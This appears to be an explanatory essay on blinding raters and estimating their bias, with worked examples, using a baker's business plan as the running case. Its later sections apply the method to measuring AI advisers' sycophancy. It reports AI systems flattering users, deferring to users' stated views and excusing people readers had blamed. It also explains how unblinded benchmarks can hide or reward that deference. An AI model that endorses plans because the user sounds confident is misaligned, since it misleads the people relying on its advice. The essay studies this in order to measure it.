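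The analyst should treat the plans, like the raters, as a sample from a larger population. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that otherwise a result applies only to the items in the experiment. An organiser wants results that also apply to the plans she will get next year. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons*, show how to run such an analysis in free software.

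The regression should also let β vary between plans and between raters, because if the effect does vary, leaving that variation out usually makes the margin of error too small. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), in which clinicians rated invented case descriptions, left out the equivalent variation between clinicians because each had rated few cases of each kind. It calls this the more conservative choice, which it usually isn't if the effect varies.

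### How many ratings it takes

Suppose the organiser wants to detect a difference of 0.5 points between the confident and doubtful versions, which means a β of 0.25. The number of ratings she needs for each version is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the residuals eᵢⱼ, and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With σ = 2 and d = 0.5, n is about 251.

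She can reach this with 84 plans if three raters score the confident version of each and three others score the doubtful one. That gives 252 ratings per version and 504 in all. If each rater scores 12 plans, she needs 42 raters. With only nine raters, each would have to score 56 plans.

Testing whether confidence raises scores as much as doubt lowers them requires far more ratings. If β is 0.25, the neutral and confident versions differ by only 0.25 points, and halving the difference quadruples the number of ratings needed, to about 1,005 per version.

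The calculation assumes that the spread is 2 for both versions, that errors are independent, that the remark has the same effect on every plan and that each rater scores both versions equally often. The spread may be larger than 2. The interval reported in the cancer trial implies a standard deviation of about 2.8, which would raise the requirement to about 490 ratings per version. But the 2.8 includes differences between trials and between clinicians, which the regression would partly remove.

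Correlated errors also raise the number of ratings needed. If errors correlate at ρ within each group of m ratings, the organiser needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many ratings as with independent errors.

| Situation | Multiplier | Ratings per version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 | 251 |
| Errors correlate at 0.1 among the three raters of the same version of a plan | 1.2 | 301 |
| Errors correlate at 0.3 among those three | 1.6 | 402 |
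| Each rater scores 12 plans, all confident or all doubtful, and his errors correlate at 0.08 | 1.88 | 472 |

A mistake that all six raters of a plan make, such as misreading the rent, does no harm because it affects both versions. The correlations in the second and third rows come from something specific to one version. For example, the remark might sound absurd next to one plan's figures and reasonable next to another's. The 0.08 in the last row comes from *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, where differences in clinicians' strictness made up about 8% of the remaining variation. Business experts may well differ more in strictness. Giving every rater both versions avoids this problem.

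More raters can't make up for too few plans. *Power contours* (2019) points out that variation between items limits the power of such experiments even with infinitely many participants. Suppose the gap between versions averages 0.5 points but varies from plan to plan with a standard deviation of 1. With ten plans, even an unlimited number of raters would detect the average gap only about a third of the time. With three raters per version, the organiser would need 116 plans for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 84 if the gap were the same for every plan.

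Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) warn in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that ordinary sample-size formulas don't cover experiments in which a sample of people rates a sample of items. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) provides a more exact formula. In its simulated example, designs meant to have 90% power achieved between 88 and 90%.

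### Do weak plans gain more?

The experiments on self-ratings suggest that confidence may help weak plans most. One more term in the regression tests this:

Rᵢⱼ = α + βsᵢⱼ + δbᵢsᵢⱼ + pᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here bᵢ is the plan's blinded soundness, in points above or below the average plan, and δ is how much the influence changes with each point of soundness. The influence on plan i is therefore β + δbᵢ. With β = 0.25 and δ = −0.1, confidence adds 0.55 points to the rating of a plan three points below average and 0.05 points to the rating of a plan two points above average.

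The blinded score must come from raters whose scores aren't used to measure the gap. If the analyst used the same scores for both, a score that was high by chance would make a plan look sound and also distort its measured gap. The raters who read the neutral versions can provide the blinded score, which is a good reason to include those versions.

Interactions like this need larger samples, as Brysbaert (2019) stresses in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments*. If soundness has a standard deviation of 2 and three raters supply each blinded score, the 84 plans would give only about a 50% chance of detecting a δ of −0.1, and an 80% chance would take around 175 plans. Even a clear result could reflect a ceiling effect, since a plan that already scores 9 has little room to gain.

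### Reading the result

Suppose the confident versions score only 0.1 points higher and the difference is not statistically significant. With 252 ratings per version, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.25 to 0.45, so β lies between −0.12 and 0.22. The organiser can rule out a large average influence but not a small one. She should also ask the raters afterwards what the planners had said about their plans. If hardly anyone remembers, the raters may not have read the remarks, and more prominent ones could still sway them.

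The organiser also can't easily check whether opposite reactions have cancelled out, because the gap for a single rater with 12 plans has a standard error of about 1.15 points. A low score for a confident plan doesn't show that a rater is immune either, because he may be harsh on everything. In the Japanese trial, Tsujimoto and colleagues found that doctors who had led research were better at marking down overstated conclusions, but much of this apparent scepticism was general strictness. Going by the trial's counts, 67% of these doctors gave the overstated conclusion less than 5 out of 10, and 50% gave the plain one less than 5. Among other doctors, the figures were 49% and 40%.

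A small difference, such as a β of 0.15, is not necessarily a mistake. In the earlier calculation of how much weight confidence deserves, a single expert could reasonably move a rating by 0.25 points for three extra points of confidence. A difference this small could still change which of two close plans ranks higher, so blinding is still worthwhile if it is easy to do.

If the difference is large, say 1.5 points, the organiser should stop using unblinded scores as a standard and have new raters score the blinded plans. Subtracting β from every confident plan's score would correct the average but overcorrect some plans and undercorrect others.

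Stated confidence may sometimes affect ratings only when planners express it as a number. For example, "I'd give this plan 9 out of 10" might raise scores while "I'm certain this will work" has no effect. That would suggest that raters anchor on the number, although they might also take the 9 as a hint about how generously to mark. Expressing the same confidence on another scale, such as "a 90% chance of success", would help to distinguish these explanations.

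The analyst has to compare the two effects directly before concluding that only the number matters. Suppose the gap is 0.5 points with numbers and 0.3 with words, each with a margin of error of 0.35. Only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 0.2 with a margin of error of about 0.5, so the analyst can't conclude that the effects differ.

### Why more raters, or raters who agree, don't solve the problem

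An organiser who can't run the experiment might be tempted to recruit a larger panel instead, but that reduces only the noise and not β. With a bias of β and n independent raters, the typical error of the average is

√(β² + σ²/n)

For a confident plan with β = 0.6 and σ = 2, this gives:

| Raters | Typical error, blinded | Typical error, after reading the remark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.09 |
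| 4 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.60 |

Twelve blinded raters, with a typical error of 0.58, would do better than any number who had read the remark. A larger biased panel can also be more misleading. With 16 raters, the margin of error around the bakery's biased average of 5.6 is 1.0, which still includes the right answer of 5. With 100 raters the margin shrinks to 0.4, and the right answer falls outside it. (Real blinded raters share some mistakes too, so their error would never reach zero.)

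Agreement among unblinded raters isn't reassuring either, because a shared bias can increase it. Suppose plans differ in soundness with a standard deviation of 1, and raters' individual errors have a standard deviation of 2. The scores of two blinded raters then correlate at 0.20. Now suppose half the planners are confident and half doubtful, regardless of how sound their plans are, and raters who read these views respond with a β of 1. The correlation between two raters rises to 0.33 because both are partly scoring the planners' confidence, while the correlation between one rater's score and the plan's soundness falls from 0.45 to 0.41.

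If every planner is equally confident, the remark raises all the scores by the same amount and leaves the correlation at 0.20. So the organiser can't tell from the level of agreement whether the panel is biased. Having even a small group of blinded raters score the same plans would be more informative, because the organiser could compare their scores with the panel's average.

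## Using the ratings to judge whether an AI adviser endorses too much

The baker also describes her plan to an AI adviser, which gives it 6 out of 10. An adviser's excess endorsement is its score minus the score that the plan's soundness warrants. The panel's average serves as an estimate of the warranted score.

### How a biased panel hides a biased adviser

If the adviser responds to the planner's stated view, its score is q + γs, where γ measures the adviser's response as β measures the panel's. Its true excess endorsement is γs. Comparing it with a panel that has also read the stated view gives

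(q + γs) − (q + βs) = (γ − β)s

Comparing the adviser's rating with the panel's subtracts the panel's bias from the adviser's. Suppose the bakery plan deserves a 4 and the adviser gives it a 6 because the baker sounds certain, so γ is 2. The adviser's excess appears to be 0.5 points if an unblinded panel averages 5.5, but 2 points if a blinded panel averages 4. With 16 raters and a margin of error of about 1 point, the 0.5-point excess would be mistaken for noise, while the 2-point excess would be detected.

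Honest advisers come off worst in this comparison.

| Adviser | Score for the bakery | Apparent excess, unblinded panel (5.5) | Apparent excess, blinded panel (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the baker's certainty | 4 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Responds as much as the unblinded panel | 5.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Responds more than the unblinded panel | 6 | 0.5 | 2 |

A benchmark that rewarded closeness to the unblinded panel would rank the honest adviser last, behind the one that flatters most. But the third adviser scores the plan 2 points higher than the first whichever panel is used. An unblinded panel can therefore help show which of two advisers is more generous, but it can't show which adviser's score is right.

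Doubtful planners need a separate calculation. If the baker had expressed doubt, the third adviser would have given her a 2, which is 2 points too low. Its average excess over equal numbers of confident and doubtful planners would be zero, even though it misjudged every plan.

### When raters know less than the adviser

Blinding can also make an adviser look worse than it is. Suppose a baker tells the adviser that the only other bakery nearby closes in June, and the adviser rates the plan 7. The rewriter accidentally leaves out the closure, so the raters give the plan a 4 when it deserves a 5. The adviser overrates the plan by 2 points but appears to overrate it by 3.

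A missing fact can also hide excess endorsement. If the rewriter had instead dropped a clause that lets the landlord end the lease after a year, the plan might deserve only a 3. An adviser that knew about the clause and still said 5 would be 2 points too generous but would appear only 1 point too generous.

To prevent both errors, the organiser can make the adviser's version by adding the stated view to the blinded plan, so that the adviser and the raters have the same facts. Keeping the facts the same is harder if the adviser can ask questions or search the web, because it may learn about the supermarket across the road and sensibly lower its score. The organiser would then have to check the conversation, add any new facts to the blinded plan and have new raters score it.

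### What a model learns from unblinded scores

Companies use human judgements to train AI systems as well as to test them. Consider a model that learns to predict the panel's scores from planners' own words. If training minimises its average squared error, the best it can do is to predict the average score for each plan and stated view:

average of R, given the plan and s = q + βs

With q = 4 and β = 1.5, raters give the confident bakery plan 5.5 on average and the doubtful one 2.5, so the model learns to rate them 3 points apart. Neither more training data nor more raters would remove this gap. The model would then score perfectly in a test against the same panel, because γ equals β and the apparent excess is zero.

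If every planner in the training data is confident, training can't separate the effect of confidence from ordinary generosity. The model may learn to add 1.5 points to every plan, including plans from planners who express no view.

Removing the planner's stated view from the model's input doesn't fully solve this if raters saw that view when they scored the plan. Confident planners may also forecast higher sales, for instance, and the model could learn to reward high forecasts because they tend to accompany confidence. It is better to train the model on the planner's original text and scores from blinded raters. The training data then includes many confident remarks but doesn't teach the model to reward them directly. The model might still use confidence as a shortcut if confident planners' plans differ in some way that it misjudges, so the company should test it on versions of the same plan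 that differ only in how confident the planner sounds.

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between two answers instead of on scores, but the same problem arises. A rater who has read the baker's remark and thinks her plan deserves 5.5 will tend to prefer an answer with a rating of 5.5 to one with a rating of 4.

#### Evidence from preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence on this by analysing 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how strongly each feature predicted people's choices.

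No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also favoured truthful answers. Optimising answers against a model of such preferences increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

The raters who made these choices were about as unblinded as raters can be. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), they had to choose as if they had written the user's request themselves. That is a sensible way to find out which cake recipe someone would find helpful, but it works poorly for judging whether the baker should resign, because it asks raters to adopt hopes that blinding would hide from them.

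Bhattacharjee and colleagues also object to counting all agreement as sycophancy, since the user may be right. They had a language model rate how much each answer agreed with the user and judge whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
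|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment collects choices from people in five countries to study differences in values. The overall preference for agreement is weak and partly deserved, but it varies a good deal between datasets. The raters' instructions may explain some of this variation, but the datasets also contain different conversations, so nobody can attribute it to the instructions alone.

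The last row is probably the closest to a business plan, but the grader helps least there because "unverifiable" only means that nobody could check the claim. We would still need a blinded panel to judge whether agreeing with the baker is appropriate.

In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether marking criteria can make a model more sycophantic. An AI judge turned values such as supportiveness and empathy into criteria, and the researchers trained a small Llama model to score well on them. Training on criteria that emphasised a value produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than training on criteria that suppressed it. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly picked values had effects in both directions. So bias in the criteria can carry over into a model's behaviour, but this experiment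 is little guide to how much bias a panel's scores would pass on.

### Human answers as a standard

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests that compares personal advice from AI systems with advice from people. One part uses 3,027 open-ended questions that people had answered in earlier studies. On average, eight language models offered emotional validation in 76% of their answers, compared with 22% for people. They accepted the asker's framing in 90%, compared with 60% for people.

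Judging by the published examples, the people were replying to the asker's own words, so the framing that swayed the models may have swayed them too. That would make the gap too small. Cheng and colleagues use the human answers as a point of comparison and don't assume they are correct. The gap shows that the models were more accommodating than people, but people might be too blunt or too kind.

The other part of ELEPHANT uses a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The top comment provides the verdict. When it blamed the poster, the models still excused the poster in 42% of cases on average (range 18 to 65%).

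These commenters had read only the poster's side of the story. Suppose 100 posters were all at fault, but 30 told the story so well that the top comment cleared them. The benchmark counts only posters whom readers blamed, so it leaves out those 30. If a model excuses all 30 and 42% of the other 70, it has excused 59 of the 100, but the benchmark reports 42%. As in the bakery problem, the benchmark misses whatever persuades both the readers and the model. The error could also run the other way, since some critics think the forum is too harsh.

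*Social Sycophancy* also shows why a test needs good plans as well as bad ones. When the researchers asked for direct advice "even if critical", one Llama 4 model excused only 8% of the posters readers had blamed, down from 34%. But it also blamed 77% of those readers had cleared, up from 38%. Similarly, an adviser that told every baker to keep her job would never overrate a bad plan, but it would be no use to a baker with a good one.

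Later work still relies on these verdicts. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) samples 1,000 posts whose authors the forum blamed, and also uses 1,000 pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. Pairs are useful because an adviser that sides with whoever is asking will contradict itself. In the bakery example, the baker could ask whether to open it, and her husband could ask whether to talk her out of it, both giving the same facts. If the adviser encourages both of them, at least one answer is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

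Another approach is to ask people how sycophantic a conversation looks. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed an eight-item questionnaire with 877 participants, who read conversations between a user and a chatbot. It measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and it distinguished chatbots instructed to flatter the user from those instructed to challenge the user. But one item is whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, which an adviser also does when it correctly praises an excellent plan. The participants also read the user's side of the conversation. The scale therefore measures an adviser's manner better than the accuracy of its verdict.

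### Varying the user's view instead

Estimating an adviser's γ, like estimating β, doesn't require knowing how good the plan is. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, varying what the user said about the text. The comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

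Botas and colleagues turn such comparisons into a number, the Pander Score. AI judges estimated how strongly each user message and each answer supported a claim. For each of 349 claims, the researchers then fitted the line

L(answer) = α + γ × L(user)

L is the log-odds of a belief, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. The Pander Score is the slope γ, averaged over the claims and multiplied by 100. These are the August 2026 results for six of the eight leading models.

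| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Suppose a model's answer expresses 50% belief in a claim when the user seems neutral. If the user instead seems 90% sure of the claim, a score of 28 means the answer moves to about 65%, and a score of 70 means it moves to 82%.

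The second column covers messages that assign a task, such as writing a report. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the user would want to know about a false assumption or where going along with it would clearly do harm. Testing an adviser only with direct questions would miss cases where it is frank when asked about a plan but goes along with a false assumption in a task. The baker might ask whether her plan is sound and get a frank answer, then ask for a resignation letter "now that the bakery is sure to succeed" and get the letter without any warning. A good adviser could write the letter and still mention the €60,000.

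The models' ranking is more reliable than their scores. Two AI systems wrote the users' messages, and every model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on one system's messages than on the other's. The test also uses single messages, whereas a real adviser may remember earlier ones. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An organiser who tests an adviser from an account with no history may therefore underestimate how readily it agrees with a baker who has been talking to it enthusiastically for weeks.

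#### Deference and generosity

One can't tell from the Pander Score what an adviser should have said. The intercept α absorbs a model's baseline support for each claim, justified or not, just as q cancels when one compares two versions of a plan. Botas and colleagues warn that their dataset is "not a truth benchmark" and that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well.

Three invented advisers show what this leaves out. All of them give the confident baker a 6 for a plan that deserves a 4.

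| Adviser | Confident version | Neutral version | Doubtful version | Deference (γ) | Generosity (neutral score minus 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A test that only varies the baker's view would reveal the fault in A, part of the fault in C and none in B. Huang and colleagues draw the same distinction by separately measuring how often a model affirms the user under a neutral prompt and how much its answers change across eight versions of the prompt. A model that affirms the user in all eight versions has a sensitivity of zero. If a model affirms the user in only four, its answers differ in 16 of the 28 pairs of versions, which gives a sensitivity of 0.57 even though it affirms the user half as often.

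The two faults need different remedies. Hiding the baker's certainty from adviser A would fix its score, but adviser B would still give the bakery a 6. Only the blinded panel's ratings can show that B scores too high, and only if the panel isn't too generous itself. If its raters score every plan a point too high, they will average 5 for the bakery, and B will seem to be only 1 point too high.

Most advisers write paragraphs instead of giving scores, so someone has to turn the advice into a number. The AI judges behind the Pander Score estimated what a person who sincerely gave the same answer would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim were true. This method works for a bakery plan if the claim is precise enough, such as "she will earn €2,500 a month by the third year without losing more than €40,000". Panel members should then estimate the probability that the same claim is true, because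 a soundness score of 6 out of 10 does not mean a 60% chance.

The people who read the advice also need blinding. In the study that checked the AI judges against human readers, the readers saw both the user's message and the answer. A reader who has just seen that the baker is certain may read a cautious reply as more encouraging than it is. For the bakery, readers should see the claim and the adviser's answer but not the baker's message.

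None of these tests includes plan ratings from blinded experts. Without those ratings, the tests can show that an adviser defers to users or is more accommodating than people are, but they can't show by how many points it overrates a bakery plan.

### Excess endorsement and harm

Even a correct measure of excess endorsement doesn't show that the adviser hurt anyone. Suppose the baker rated her own plan 9 before she asked, and moves halfway towards whatever rating the adviser gives. The adviser's 6 brings her down to 7.5, closer to the 4 that the plan deserves. An honest 4 would have brought her down to 6.5. The adviser's 2 points of excess leave her rating 1 point higher than an honest answer would have, but she is still better off than if she had asked nobody.

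Conlon and Schwardmann found something similar in real decisions. Each of their 1,500 participants completed 10 of 30 tasks, such as investing money or deciding how much to give a stranger. For each task, participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a few minutes with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

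Among people who decided alone, those leaning towards a higher choice chose about 1.03 standard deviations higher than those leaning towards a lower one. Despite its sycophancy, the ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning higher by 0.11 standard deviations and raised the choices of people leaning lower by 0.10, which narrowed the gap by 0.22. The gap narrowed by 0.13 when the researchers measured participants' certainty about their choices, instead of the choices themselves, in the three yes-or-no tasks. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

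The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Sycophancy thus made the chatbot less helpful, but participants could see this only by comparing it with a better adviser. Compared with having no adviser, the ordinary chatbot still helped on tasks with a correct answer, reducing errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

On the other tasks, moving people closer together isn't necessarily an improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that participants also became more certain they had chosen well. That is weak evidence of improvement, because the more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty more than the ordinary one while apparently reducing errors less. A planner's satisfaction with her adviser could mislead in the same way.

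A flattering adviser could still harm the baker. Her plan concerns her own skill and a career she hopes for, while the participants had little personal attachment to most of their tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more damage where people's identity or ego is involved. She could also return to the adviser every evening for a month. If the plan deserves a 4, flattery could do more harm if she began with doubts. If she had rated it 3 before asking, the same 6 from the adviser would have moved her to 4.5, while an honest 4 would have moved her to 3.5.

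An organiser could measure harm directly with a blinded panel and enough planners. Each planner would rate her own plan, and the organiser would randomly assign her to talk to the adviser, to a version of it that isn't given her stated view, or to nobody. She would then rate the plan again. The harm or benefit is how much the gap between her rating and the blinded score changes, compared across the three groups. Unblinded scores would spoil this test too, because a panel that had read the planners' confidence would score the plans closer to the planners' own ratings, making their overconfidence look smaller than it was.
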